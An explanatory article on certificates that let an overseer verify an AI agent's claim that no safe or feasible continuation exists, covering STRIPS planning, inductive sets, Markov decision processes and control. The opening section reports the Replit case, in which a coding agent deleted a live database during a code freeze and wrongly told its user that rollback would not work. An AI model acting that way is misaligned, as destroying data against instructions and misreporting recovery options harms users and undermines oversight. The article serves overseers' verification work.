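# Checkable proofs that an AI agent has no safe way to continue

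## When an agent reports that nothing can be done

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and reads the results before choosing again. Sometimes an agent stops and reports that no safe course of action is left, perhaps because it cannot recover some lost data or cannot finish its task without breaking a rule. The agent's overseer, the person or program in charge of it, then has to decide whether to believe the report, and could demand a proof. Since 2017, researchers in automated planning, the field of AI that studies how programs find sequences of actions, have developed proofs that no plan exists, in a form that a small independent program can check. An overseer of AI agents might use the same method.

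A case from July 2025 shows why an overseer might want to check an agent's report that nothing can be done. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

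Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and announced improvements to the rollback system. The account of what the agent said about rollback is based on Lemkin's posts. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known which recovery options existed. Either way, it gave him no evidence he could check when he had to decide what to do. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

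### How often AI models get the verdict wrong

A model can err by calling a solvable task impossible, as the Replit agent did, or by continuing with a task that has no solution. Most tests from 2025 and 2026 focus on the second error, which is common.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 50 planning tasks described in ordinary English. A program used a formal model of each task, hidden from the AI models, to check whether every action was allowed and whether any plan existed. Ten of the tasks had no solution, usually because of one small change, such as removing the only truck in a destination city. Four models from OpenAI and Google attempted every task under six prompting strategies and three agent designs. In 360 attempts at impossible tasks, the models recognised that the task was impossible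 32 times (8.9%). They wrongly declared a task impossible once in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks.

When one of these models reported that a task was impossible, it was right 32 times out of 33. The main problem for an overseer would have been the impossible tasks that the models failed to report. In the agent runs, about nine in ten of these missed cases ended when the agent attempted an action whose requirements were not met, which the researchers treated as a safety violation. These results call for caution because 13 of the 22 detections outside the agent runs came from a single task, in which a robot's grippers could never pick up a ball. The researchers also deliberately chose older models, of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 generation, that do not reason at length before answering.

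That near-perfect record does not carry over to other settings. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) describes a system that locates buttons and other elements on a computer screen, with a component that rejects impossible instructions, such as a click on a button that does not exist. One version of the component rejected 68.5% of 54 impossible instructions and wrongly rejected 3.3% of 510 feasible ones. That is about 37 correct rejections and 17 false ones, so nearly a third of its "impossible" verdicts were wrong. Feasible requests usually far outnumber impossible ones, so even a low rate of false alarms can make a large share of such verdicts wrong.

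Longer reasoning helps models detect that a task is impossible. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, showed models pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest route or a statement that none exists. In a group of 14 mazes without a route, GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off got one right, and GPT-5.5 at a medium reasoning setting got all 14. On ten larger mazes, GPT-5.5 identified all three that had no route, but it also reported that another had none when a route of 41 steps existed. One maze is thin evidence, but Rodríguez Salgado offers an explanation. The models search for a route step by step in text, and a long route can exceed the amount of text they may produce. A model then reports that no route exists when it has only failed to find one.

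People who build such tests can make a similar mistake. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that AI agents could complete with a fixed set of tools, recorded which tools every successful run had used, and removed those tools to create 1,036 supposedly impossible tasks. They told nine models to reply with the word STOP if a required tool was missing. GPT-5.5 carried on anyway in 23.5% of cases on average, and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. (Dividing the work between one model that plans and another that executes reduced the figure to 2.6% for the best pair.) Two annotators then reviewed a sample of 283 tasks and found that 15 should not have been labelled impossible. In eight of the 15, another tool could do the same job, even though every successful run had used the missing one. For instance, the researchers had removed a dictionary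 but left a wiki and a search engine.

How often a model refuses an impossible task also depends on why the task is impossible. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used four methods to turn 100 ordinary tasks into 400 impossible ones. GPT-5 refused 80% of the tasks with contradictory constraints, 75% of those that lacked a necessary tool and 40% of those that lacked necessary information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72%, 16% and 19% respectively. The missing-tool tasks are probably the closest match to the situation of an agent that has lost its means of recovery, and the two models' refusal rates on them differ widely.

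Refusal rates on impossible tasks are a weak measure on their own, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, dealt with the opposite bias in logic. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Many of the 12 models they tested scored well by conventional measures while tending to answer "satisfiable" to nearly everything. They therefore built pairs of almost identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only when a model judged both correctly. *SATBench* (2025), a collection of logic puzzles, points to the same bias. Models averaged 67.3% on hard satisfiable puzzles but 39.3% on hard unsatisfiable ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. An overseer testing an agent's verdicts should use the same paired design, with scenarios that differ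 in one detail, such as whether a backup exists.

Training can improve these numbers. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that models confuse problems that have no solution with problems that exceed their own ability. They trained models on a mixture of solvable and unsolvable questions and reached a detection rate above 85%. The newest models in any of these tests date from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have followed, so the rates will soon be out of date. But even with a more accurate model, Lemkin could not have told from the verdict alone whether it was true, because a less accurate model's verdict would look the same.

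### Verdicts that come with evidence

Computer science has a long-standing answer to this problem. A program or AI model called the solver searches for a plan and gives a verdict, either that it has found one or that none exists. Along with the verdict, it produces data called a certificate. A small, trusted program called the checker reads the certificate and accepts or rejects it, so nobody has to trust the solver.

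A solver that works this way is called a certifying algorithm. *Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2020) quotes the 2011 definition by McConnell and colleagues, in which the algorithm supplies, with each output, an easily verified proof that no bug has compromised that particular output. The solver may still contain bugs that affect other outputs. Eriksson and colleagues place this approach between unit tests, which check a program on a few inputs chosen in advance, and a full mathematical proof of the program, which covers all possible inputs but takes great effort. A full proof is not currently feasible for a large language model, so checking each answer as it arrives is a more realistic aim.

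*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) formally describes a checker that receives an input x, an output y and a witness w (another word for the certificate). The checker accepts if and only if w proves that y is a correct output for x. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) separates two facts that somebody has to establish before anyone relies on the checker. The first is the mathematical fact that a valid witness implies a correct output, and the second is that the checker's code correctly tests whether the witness is valid.

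Both works use an example that happens to involve a claim of impossibility. Take a group of people, some of whom are willing to work together, and divide them into as many separate pairs of willing partners as possible. A solver returns a set of pairs and claims that no larger set exists. Its witness is a whole number for each person, chosen so that any two willing partners either include someone numbered 1 or share the same number, 2 or higher. Someone numbered 1 can belong to only one pair, and n people who share a higher number can form at most n/2 pairs among themselves, rounded down. Writing nᵢ for the count of people with number i, no arrangement can contain more than

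n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

pairs. If the solver's arrangement has exactly that many, it is the largest possible. With three people who are all willing to work with one another, the solver can number everyone 2. The limit is then ⌊3/2⌋ = 1, and nobody needs to try the other pairings. The algorithm that finds the pairs is among the more complex ones in LEDA, a library of such algorithms. Its checker fits on one page.

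### A plan proves itself

A planner can conclude that a plan exists or that none does. The first verdict is easy to certify because the plan itself is the certificate. A checker applies the actions in order from the current state, confirms that each is allowed at that point, and then tests whether the goal holds. Planning researchers have used a program called VAL for this since 2003. With such tools, it matters little who or what proposes the plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, against 234 for the strongest conventional planner. A validation tool checked the plans, so the researchers could count the successes without trusting the model.

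"No plan exists" is a claim about every possible course of action, so no single course of action can prove it. *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (Nicodemus, 2026) illustrates this with Rush Hour, a sliding puzzle in which the player moves cars back and forth to let a red car leave a crowded grid. If the red car can get out, a list of moves proves it. If it can't, the player only accumulates failed attempts, which would also happen with a very hard but solvable puzzle.

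For a long time, planning researchers had no tool for checking a planner's claim that a task was unsolvable. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017) recall in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* that the first international competition for proving unsolvability used a penalty to discourage guessing. A planner that wrongly declared a task unsolvable lost its standing in that whole group of tasks. This can work in a competition, where the organisers can find out that a task has a solution, but the overseer of a live agent doesn't know whether there is one.

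Eriksson and colleagues set out four requirements for a useful certificate. Every unsolvable task should have one. Producing it should add only reasonable overhead to the solver's work, and checking it should take reasonable effort relative to its size. One type of certificate should also serve many solvers, so that a single checker is enough. This last requirement matters to an overseer who expects to replace the AI model every few months but wants to keep the same checker.

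### A database, a backup and a key

A certificate can only concern a precisely stated task. The standard notation in planning is STRIPS, which dates from 1971. A STRIPS planning task has four parts, ⟨V, A, I, G⟩: a finite set V of variables that are each true or false, a finite set A of actions, a starting state I and a goal G. A state s is the set of variables that are true at one moment, and everything outside the set is false. Each action a comes with three sets of variables:

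- pre(a), the preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen;
- add(a), which the action makes true;
- del(a), which the action makes false.

An action a is applicable in state s if all its preconditions are in s, written pre(a) ⊆ s. Applying it removes the variables in del(a) from s and then adds those in add(a), which gives the state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). A state satisfies the goal if it contains every variable in G. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable when its turn comes, that ends in a state satisfying the goal. If no plan exists, the task is unsolvable.

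A much simplified version of the Replit situation needs three variables. The variable db is true when the database exists, backup is true when a backup exists, and key is true when the agent holds the key that unlocks the backup. There are five actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| restore | backup, key | db | – |
| make_backup | db | backup | – |
| drop_db | – | – | db |
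| drop_backup | – | – | backup |
| make_key | – | key | – |

The overseer wants the database back, so the recovery goal is {db}. Suppose first that the agent is in the state {backup}, with a backup but no key. It proposes make_key followed by restore. The action make_key has no preconditions, so the checker moves to {backup, key}. Both preconditions of restore now hold, so the checker moves to {db, backup, key}, finds db and accepts the plan.

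Suppose the agent has deleted both the database and the backup, reached the state {key}, and reported that recovery is impossible. The report covers only the model's five actions. If the hosting company also kept old versions of the database, the model would need a sixth action, rollback, and the report could be false.

The overseer could ask the checker to run sequences of actions in the model. Three of the actions have no preconditions, so there are at least 3¹⁰ = 59,049 executable sequences of ten actions. Even if the checker ran them all and none brought the database back, that alone would not rule out a sequence of eleven that did. The checker could examine every state instead, since three variables allow only 2³ = 8. But a model with 300 variables allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far too many to list.

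The agent could also explain itself in a fluent paragraph, but the overseer would then be judging prose again. Instead, the agent would need to provide something short enough to store, simple enough for a small program to check, and sufficient to rule out every sequence of actions from {key}, however long.

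## Stating what "no safe continuation" means

An agent that has deleted a database and its backup might report that it has no safe way to continue. The overseer could take this to mean that the database cannot be restored, or that further harm is now unavoidable. Even if the database is lost, the agent may be able to avoid further harm by doing nothing. If actions can have several outcomes, the report could also mean that no plan is sure to work, or that every plan is unlikely to work. Each claim needs its own kind of certificate, so an overseer who demands a proof has to specify which claim to prove.

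The overseer marks two sets of states in the model. The recovery goal R contains the states that count as recovered, and U contains the unsafe states, which the agent must never enter. A recovery plan is a sequence of actions that ends in R without passing through U. The agent's current state, s, is neither recovered nor unsafe.

### The agent cannot get back

The state s is unrecoverable if no recovery plan starts there. The certificate is a set S of states, and the checker tests three conditions:

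1. S contains s.
2. S contains no state in R.
3. Every action available in a state of S leads to a state in S or to an unsafe state.

If a valid certificate exists, there is no recovery plan. Any plan starts in S, and every action from S leads either to a state in S or to an unsafe state. A recovery plan must avoid unsafe states, so it would stay in S however long it is. But S contains no recovered state, so the plan could never reach one.

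Without the exception for unsafe states, this is the inductive certificate of Eriksson and colleagues. They showed that every unsolvable state has such a certificate, since the solver can use the set of all states the agent can reach from it. Here the solver can use the set of all states the agent can reach without entering an unsafe one, so every true claim has a certificate. This set may be too large to list and need a compact representation.

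In the database example, the agent was in the state {key}, with no database and no backup. Suppose the hosting company also offers an action restore_server, which brings the database back but overwrites other customers' data. This action makes both db and a new variable, overwritten, true. The overseer marks every state where overwritten is true as unsafe. The certificate then consists of two states, {key} and the empty state, in which every variable is false. In both, restore cannot run because there is no backup, and make_backup cannot run because there is no database. The two drop actions change nothing, make_key leads to {key}, and restore_server leads to an unsafe state, so no recovery plan exists. If the overseer had forgotten to mark the states with overwritten as unsafe, the solver would have returned restore_server as a plan.

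### The agent cannot stay safe

A stronger claim is that every course of action from s eventually enters an unsafe state. The set S alone does not prove this, because it may contain a harmless loop. In the database example, the agent can repeat make_key forever without harming anyone.

The model should include waiting, with its effects, as an action, so that every safe state has at least one available action. The certificate is then a set S and a whole number r(t), 0 or higher, for each state t in S. The checker tests that S contains s and that every action available in a state t of S leads either to an unsafe state or to a state t′ in S with r(t′) < r(t). Each safe step lowers r by at least 1, and r cannot fall below 0, so the agent can take at most r(s) safe steps.

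When the claim is true and the model has finitely many states, such numbers exist, because the solver can set r(t) to the largest number of safe steps possible from t. If there were no largest number, some safe run would be long enough to visit the same state twice, and the agent could repeat that loop forever, which would contradict the claim.

A drone is flying over water with 3 units of charge, 5 steps from the nearest charger. Every action uses 1 unit, whether the drone flies a step or hovers. It can recharge only at the charger, and it falls into the water if its charge reaches 0 anywhere else. If d is the distance to the charger and c is the charge, the certificate is the set of all states with d > c and c ≥ 1, and the falling number is c.

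The starting state is in the set because 5 > 3. Each action lowers the charge by 1 and the distance by at most 1, so the distance still exceeds the charge. The drone cannot recharge, because the distance is never 0 in this set. If the charge is now 0, the distance is above 0 and the drone is in the water. Otherwise the new state is in the set and its number is lower by 1. The drone falls on its third action, 2 steps short of the charger even if it flies straight towards it.

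Suppose instead that hovering uses no charge. The distance still always exceeds the charge, so the drone cannot reach the charger. But it can hover forever, so no falling number exists, and the overseer has time to send help.

The conditions for proving that an agent *can* stay safe are easier to satisfy than those for proving that it cannot, because they require only one suitable input per state instead of covering every input. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) gives the usual conditions for a controlled system, which require a function that is at most 0 at the start and above 0 in every unsafe state. Wherever the function is at most 0, at least one input must keep it there. If the model leaves out one of the agent's actions, a proof that the agent can stay safe remains valid, but a proof that it cannot may fail.

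### The agent cannot guarantee recovery

So far each action has had one outcome. In practice an attempt to restore a backup may succeed or fail, and other people or programs may change things in the meantime. The agent then needs a strategy, a rule that chooses each action based on what has already happened. The claim is now that no strategy reaches R safely under every possible sequence of outcomes.

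The certificate consists of a set S and a counter-strategy, which names one possible outcome for every action available in every state of S. The checker tests that S contains s and no recovered state, that the model allows each named outcome, and that each named outcome lies in S or is unsafe. Whatever strategy the agent follows, the named outcomes could occur one after another. The agent would then stay in S or enter an unsafe state, so no strategy guarantees recovery.

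In a finite model, this certificate also exists whenever the claim is true. The solver can let S be the set of safe states from which the agent cannot guarantee recovery. If some action in such a state had only safe outcomes outside S, the agent could take that action and guarantee recovery from there. So every action in a state in S has at least one outcome that is in S or unsafe, and the solver can record that outcome in the counter-strategy.

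Certificates for games have a similar shape. *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* (2026) describes one for games with two players and chance events. It includes a set of states and a strategy for one player that depends only on the current state. No opponent's move or chance event leads out of the set, and the player always has a move that stays in it. A program can check the certificate in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. In a proof that an AI agent has no safe continuation, the agent takes the opponent's place, so the proof has to cover every move the agent could make but needs only one reply to each.

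This claim can be true even when recovery is very likely, so an overseer should be careful with it. Suppose that restoring a backup works half the time and otherwise leaves the backup intact. A counter-strategy that selects "failure" every time is valid, yet an agent that keeps trying will almost certainly succeed. The checking procedure in *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* likewise counts an endless cycle of bad luck as a loss, even if the cycle has probability zero. To show that recovery is impossible even with good luck, the solver has to return to the set S used for an unrecoverable state and show that *every* outcome of every action is in S or unsafe.

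### The best chance of recovery is small

If the probabilities of the outcomes are known, the overseer can model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, in which taking action a in state t leads to each state t′ with a known probability P(t, a, t′). The overseer picks a threshold λ, such as 1%, and the claim is that no strategy gives the agent a probability of recovery above λ.

The certificate gives each state t a number x(t) between 0 and 1. Unsafe states count as final and get 0, and recovered states get 1. For every other state and every action available there, the checker tests that

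x(t) ≥ Σ P(t, a, t′) · x(t′),

where the sum runs over all states t′. The right-hand side is the average of the numbers after the action, weighted by probability. The checker also tests that x(s) ≤ λ.

This is enough, by induction on the number of actions n. The best chance of recovering within 0 actions is 1 in recovered states and 0 elsewhere, so it is at most x(s) in every state s. If the best chance of recovering within n actions is at most x(s) in every state, then by the inequality the same is true for n + 1 actions. The chance of ever recovering from s is therefore at most x(s).

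Suppose the backup is damaged. Restoring it at once works with probability 0.3. The agent can instead run a repair tool, which works with probability 0.5, and then restore the repaired backup, which works with probability 0.8. Any failure destroys the backup. The certificate assigns 0.4 to the damaged backup, 0.8 to the repaired one and 0 to the destroyed one. For the damaged backup, the checker computes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 for restoring at once and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4 for repairing first. Neither exceeds the assigned 0.4. For the repaired backup, it computes 0.8, which doesn't exceed the assigned 0.8, so the agent's chance of success is at most 40%. In the earlier case, where the agent can retry an even bet forever, the condition is x ≥ 0.5 + 0.5x. Only x = 1 satisfies it, so no certificate can show that the chance of success is small.

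If x(s) = 0, the inequality can hold only if x is also 0 at every possible outcome of every action. The agent then cannot leave the set of states where x = 0, so the certificate for an unrecoverable state is the special case λ = 0.

Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, derived such certificates from Farkas' lemma, a result on when a system of linear inequalities has no solution. They assume that, whatever the agent does, it always has some chance of ending in the goal or a failure state. Models in which the agent can loop forever need preprocessing. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, gave certificates that work for every finite Markov decision process.

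Chatterjee and colleagues also used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that valid certificates imply correct bounds, and generated a checker from that work. Their two main methods together solved and certified 396 of 447 test instances. The checker usually finished within 30 seconds on models with up to about a million states. It uses exact fractions, because ordinary rounding in the solver had produced many invalid certificates. They did not verify the program that turns a model description into a Markov decision process, so an error there could go unnoticed.

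Their work also covers the claim that the agent cannot stay safe for actions with random outcomes. Each state gets a number, which is 0 for unsafe states, and every action in every other state must have at least one possible outcome with a lower number. Every strategy then carries some risk of reaching an unsafe state. If this condition holds throughout a finite set of states that the agent can leave only by entering an unsafe state, the agent eventually enters one with probability 1.

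The choice between these formats matters little for proofs of impossibility. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adapts Farkas certificates to cover every state at once and finds that, for upper bounds, they are essentially the same as fixed-point certificates. The two differ for lower bounds, which an agent would need in order to show that recovery is likely.

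All these certificates require known probabilities. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) studied programs that can only try actions and observe the results. They considered the opposite claim, that a fixed strategy reaches its target with probability 1, and proved that no number of samples based only on the size of the model is enough to learn or check a certificate. In their example, a state almost always leads back to itself but leads to the target with a tiny probability ε. Until the program observes that rare step, the model looks the same as one in which the target is unreachable.

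This applies directly to an agent that reports failure after many attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the agent needs 2,995 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Akshay and colleagues found that a known lower limit on every nonzero probability removes the obstacle. If the overseer knows that any possible success has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, then 2,995 failures in a row are strong evidence that success is impossible. That evidence is still statistical, and the limit has to come from knowledge of the system.

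### No continuous motion reaches the target

The drone moved in whole steps, but a real drone's position changes continuously. Henrion and Korda (2012), in *Convex computation of the region of attraction of polynomial control systems*, study systems whose state x changes at a rate f(t, x, u), where t is time and u is a control input. The state must stay within a permitted set X and the input within a set U_c, and the state must be in a target set at time T. The recoverable region consists of every starting state from which some permitted input meets these conditions.

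To prove that a starting state x₀ lies outside this region, a solver supplies a function v(t, x) with three properties:

- v never increases along a permitted motion, so ∂v/∂t + ∇v · f(t, x, u) ≤ 0 for all permitted t, x and u;
- v(T, x) ≥ 0 for every x in the target set;
- v(0, x₀) < 0.

Along any permitted motion from x₀, v starts below 0 and cannot rise, so it is still below 0 at time T. Since v is at least 0 everywhere in the target set, the system cannot be in that set at time T.

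Let x be the drone's distance from the charger, which it can change at any rate u between −1 and 1. Its charge lasts until T = 3, and the target is x = 0. The function v(t, x) = 3 − t − x is the remaining charge minus the distance. It changes at the rate −1 − u, which is never positive, so v cannot increase. The drone starts at x = 5, where v = 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, but v is 0 at the target at time 3, so the drone cannot arrive in time. This is the same argument as before, with a function in place of a set.

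The states with v(0, x) ≥ 0 form an outer bound, a region that contains every recoverable state and perhaps some others. Henrion and Korda search for v among polynomials and prove the inequalities by writing certain expressions with sums of squares, which cannot be negative. Under mild conditions, the volume of the gap between the outer bound and the true region shrinks to zero as the maximum degree of the polynomials increases. *Controller design and region of attraction estimation for nonlinear dynamical systems* (2013) extends the method to targets that the system may reach at any time and computes inner bounds, which contain only recoverable states. For a state between the two bounds, the overseer has no proof that recovery is possible or that it is impossible.

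In linear systems without limits on the inputs, a single vector can be enough to prove that no inputs produce a required change of state. *Revisiting The PBH Test* (2026) considers a required change Δx and a matrix C that converts a sequence of inputs into the change they produce. The certificate is a vector y with Cᵀy = 0 and yᵀΔx ≠ 0. Every change the inputs can produce is orthogonal to y, but Δx is not, so no inputs can produce Δx.

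Many real agents are hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete steps such as switching a motor on. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that no program can always determine whether a hybrid system can reach a given state. This is true even for a simple machine with ordinary clocks and one stopwatch (a clock that can pause). The problem becomes decidable under strict conditions: each variable must change independently, at a rate within a set range, and get a new value whenever that range changes.

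This result also means that, whatever certificate format the overseer chooses, some true claims of impossibility about hybrid systems have no finite certificate that a program can check. If every such claim had one, a program could alternate between searching for a plan and trying every possible certificate, shortest first. One of the searches would eventually succeed, so the program would decide a question that Henzinger and colleagues proved undecidable.

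### From a plan to a state

Sometimes the claim is about a plan. An agent might propose a plan with 20 actions, and a monitoring program might report that the first seven lead to a dead end. To prove this, the program supplies the number 7 and a certificate for the state reached after the seventh action. The checker runs the first seven actions in the model and checks the certificate against the resulting state. If the certificate is valid, neither the remaining 13 actions nor any other continuation from that state leads to a recovery.

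This works because a state describes the situation completely, so what can happen next does not depend on how the agent got there. If a rule depends on the past, such as "never email a customer twice", the model needs a variable that records whether the agent has already emailed the customer. If actions have several possible outcomes, the proof must also specify which outcomes lead to the dead end, and it then shows only that the plan might end there.

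A claim that no plan exists can also mean that the agent cannot reach a place every plan must pass through. Sarwar and Ray (2025), in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, give the example of a battery-powered rover on a grid of 25 cells that must collect soil from cell 1 and rock from cell 14 and then reach its base. Mountains and craters block some cells, so every valid plan visits cells 6, 1, 2, 3, 8, 13 and 14 in that order. The rover starts with 10 units of charge and uses 1 unit in most cells, 2 where it collects samples and 3 on slopes. Their method finds that cell 13 is the first of these cells the rover cannot reach, which explains why the task is impossible. Their definition of a task limits the number of actions, so such a result does not rule out longer plans.

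### Bad prefixes and doomed program points

Two older lines of research deal with claims that every continuation fails. One is runtime verification, in which a program called a monitor watches a running system and raises an alarm when something goes wrong. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) uses Kupferman and Vardi's definition of a bad prefix, which is a finite piece of behaviour that cannot be continued in any way that satisfies the required property. For "the agent never deletes the database", any run that includes a deletion is a bad prefix. "The database exists again at some point" has no bad prefix by itself, since the database could always come back later. Ruling that out requires a model of the available actions.

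Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives an example in which a model lets a monitor conclude more than it could from observations alone. The model allows exactly one special event, which is either an error or a harmless signal, so once the harmless signal has occurred, the monitor can conclude that no error will ever follow. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) includes the model in its definition of a verdict. Its monitor reports a violation when every continuation that the model allows violates the property, which closely matches the claims in this section. Such a verdict means that the agent cannot stay safe if the required property is "never enter an unsafe state", or that it cannot reach the recovery goal safely if the property is "reach the recovery goal safely".

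Both verdicts depend on a model that fits what has already happened. If the model allows no continuation, any statement about "every continuation" is vacuously true and therefore worthless. The VARANUS monitor rejects behaviour that its model does not allow, and a checker for agents should do the same. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) adds a separate verdict for cases where later observations contradict the model, and this verdict replaces an earlier one of success or violation. An overseer should likewise withdraw acceptance of an impossibility proof if the agent later does something the model ruled out.

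The other line of research is about finding errors in ordinary programs. In *It's Doomed; We Can Prove It*, Hoenicke, Leino and colleagues (2009) call a point in a program doomed if every execution that passes through it fails. In one of their examples, a function tests whether a pointer is empty and, if it is, tries to print the value it points to, so every execution that takes that branch crashes.

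Hoenicke and colleagues count an execution that never ends as a failure. A doomed point is therefore similar to an unrecoverable state, with normal termination as the recovery goal, and the proof needs no falling number. Their tool builds a logical formula that is true exactly when no execution from that point can terminate normally, and gives it to a theorem prover. At a loop, the tool discards its information about the variables that the loop changes. This can add executions that the real program lacks, but it never removes one that ends normally. The tool may therefore miss a doomed point, but every point it reports is doomed. For the same reason, the set S in a certificate may safely include states that the agent can never reach.

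The table below lists what the checker tests for each claim.

| Claim | Certificate | What the checker tests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot get back | A set S of states | S contains s and no recovered state; every action from S leads to S or to an unsafe state |
| The agent cannot stay safe | A set S and a whole number for each state in it | S contains s; every action from S leads to an unsafe state or to a state in S with a lower number |
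| The agent cannot guarantee recovery | A set S and one named outcome for each action in each state | S contains s and no recovered state; the model allows every named outcome, and each lies in S or is unsafe |
| The chance of recovery is at most λ | A number x(t) from 0 to 1 for each state | Recovered states have 1 and unsafe states 0; no action raises the average above x(t) in any other state; x(s) ≤ λ |
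| No continuous motion reaches the target by time T | A function v(t, x) | v never rises along a permitted motion; v ≥ 0 on the target at time T; v < 0 at the start |

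## Proof by a set of states that cannot be left

To prove that an agent cannot get back, a solver has to find a suitable set of states, and a checker has to test that set without listing every state in it. Planning researchers have written programs that do both for tasks in which every action has exactly one outcome.

When the model has no unsafe states, the set S must meet three conditions: it contains the current state s, it contains no goal state, and no action leads out of it. Eriksson and colleagues (2017) call any set that meets the third condition inductive.

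Eriksson, Röger and Helmert's *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* illustrates this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. Once a box is against an outer wall, the player can slide it along the wall but can never get behind it to push it away. The states with the box at that wall form an inductive set. If the box's target square is not along that wall, this set proves that the puzzle is unsolvable.

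A state s has an inductive certificate exactly when s is unsolvable. If S is a certificate for s, every sequence of actions from s stays in S and so never reaches a goal state. If s is unsolvable, the set of all states the agent can reach from s is a certificate. This set contains no goal state, because otherwise there would be a plan from s. No action leads out of the set, because the agent can also reach the resulting state from s.

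The set of states reachable from s is the smallest certificate for s, because the third condition requires every certificate to include all of them. The largest is the set of all unsolvable states in the model. A solver may use any inductive set between these two, so it can pick one with a short description. This freedom also helps the checker. *Certifying Planning Systems* (Eriksson, 2019) points out that a checker might have to explore every reachable state to confirm that S is exactly the set of reachable states.

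The same idea appears outside planning in model checkers, programs that test whether a hardware or software system can reach an error state. Eriksson cites 2015 work by Conchon, Mebsout and Zaïdi, whose model checker supplies a formula that is true at the start, stays true after every step and is false in every error state, with no noticeable loss of speed. Within planning, *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) uses sets of state-cost pairs to prove that no plan costs less than a given amount.

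### The database example

The agent is in the state {key}, without a database or a backup, and the goal is {db}. Instead of listing states, the solver returns the formula

¬db ∧ ¬backup,

which means "not db and not backup". It stands for every state in which both variables are false. With only three variables in the model, those are {key} and the empty state.

The state {key} satisfies the formula, so it is in the set. Every goal state has db true, so none is in the set. The checker goes through the actions to check the third condition.

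| Action | What happens in a state without db and backup |
|---|---|
| restore | It cannot run, because it needs backup |
| make_backup | It cannot run, because it needs db |
| drop_db | Nothing changes, because db is already false |
| drop_backup | Nothing changes, because backup is already false |
| make_key | key becomes true; db and backup stay false |

No action leads out of the set, so no sequence of these actions brings the database back, whatever its length.

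Suppose the model also has 297 variables for log files, user accounts and other matters unrelated to recovery. The formula now covers 2²⁹⁸ states, about 5 × 10⁸⁹, but it still consists of two literals (variables or their negations). The checker tests any further actions that change the unrelated variables once each, and an action passes as long as it does not make db or backup true.

If the solver had returned ¬db alone, the checker would have rejected it, because that larger set includes {backup, key}, where restore brings the database back. Recovery from {key} would still be impossible, so a rejected certificate does not show that a plan exists; the solver may have chosen the wrong set. If the model included a rollback action that could always bring the database back, every certificate would fail, because the claim that recovery is impossible would be false.

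A checker for ordinary planning tasks knows nothing about unsafe states, but the overseer can build the safety rule into the model. Take restore_server, the action that recovers the database by overwriting other customers' data. The overseer adds a variable called clean, which is true at the start. The action restore_server deletes it, no action can make it true again, and the goal becomes {db, clean}. A plan that uses restore_server can then never reach the goal. The new certificate is

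(¬db ∨ ¬clean) ∧ (¬backup ∨ ¬clean),

where ∨ means "or". It covers the states where neither the database nor a backup exists, together with all states where the agent has already done the damage. The action restore_server now leads to a state in the set. The actions restore and make_backup can run only where clean is already false, and it stays false. This method requires that each action either always or never leads to an unsafe state. If that depends on the situation, the overseer has to split the action into separate cases.

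### Why the format of the set matters

A formula can describe a huge set in a few symbols, but it can also make the certificate hard to check. Testing whether s is in the set is easy, since the checker only has to fill in the values of the variables. For the other two conditions, the checker must decide whether one formula implies another. No known method does this quickly in every case for unrestricted formulas, so even a short certificate could take too long to check.

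Eriksson and colleagues therefore consider formats in which the checker runs in time polynomial in the size of the certificate and the task, and they concentrate on three of these formats.

A binary decision diagram, or BDD, is a graph that works like a flow chart. Each decision node tests one variable and has one exit for true and one for false, and every path ends at "in the set" or "not in the set". All paths test the variables in the same order, and identical parts of the graph are stored only once. The diagram for ¬db ∧ ¬backup tests only db and then backup. To determine whether one set lies inside another, the checker intersects the first set's diagram with the complement of the second's and tests whether the result is empty.

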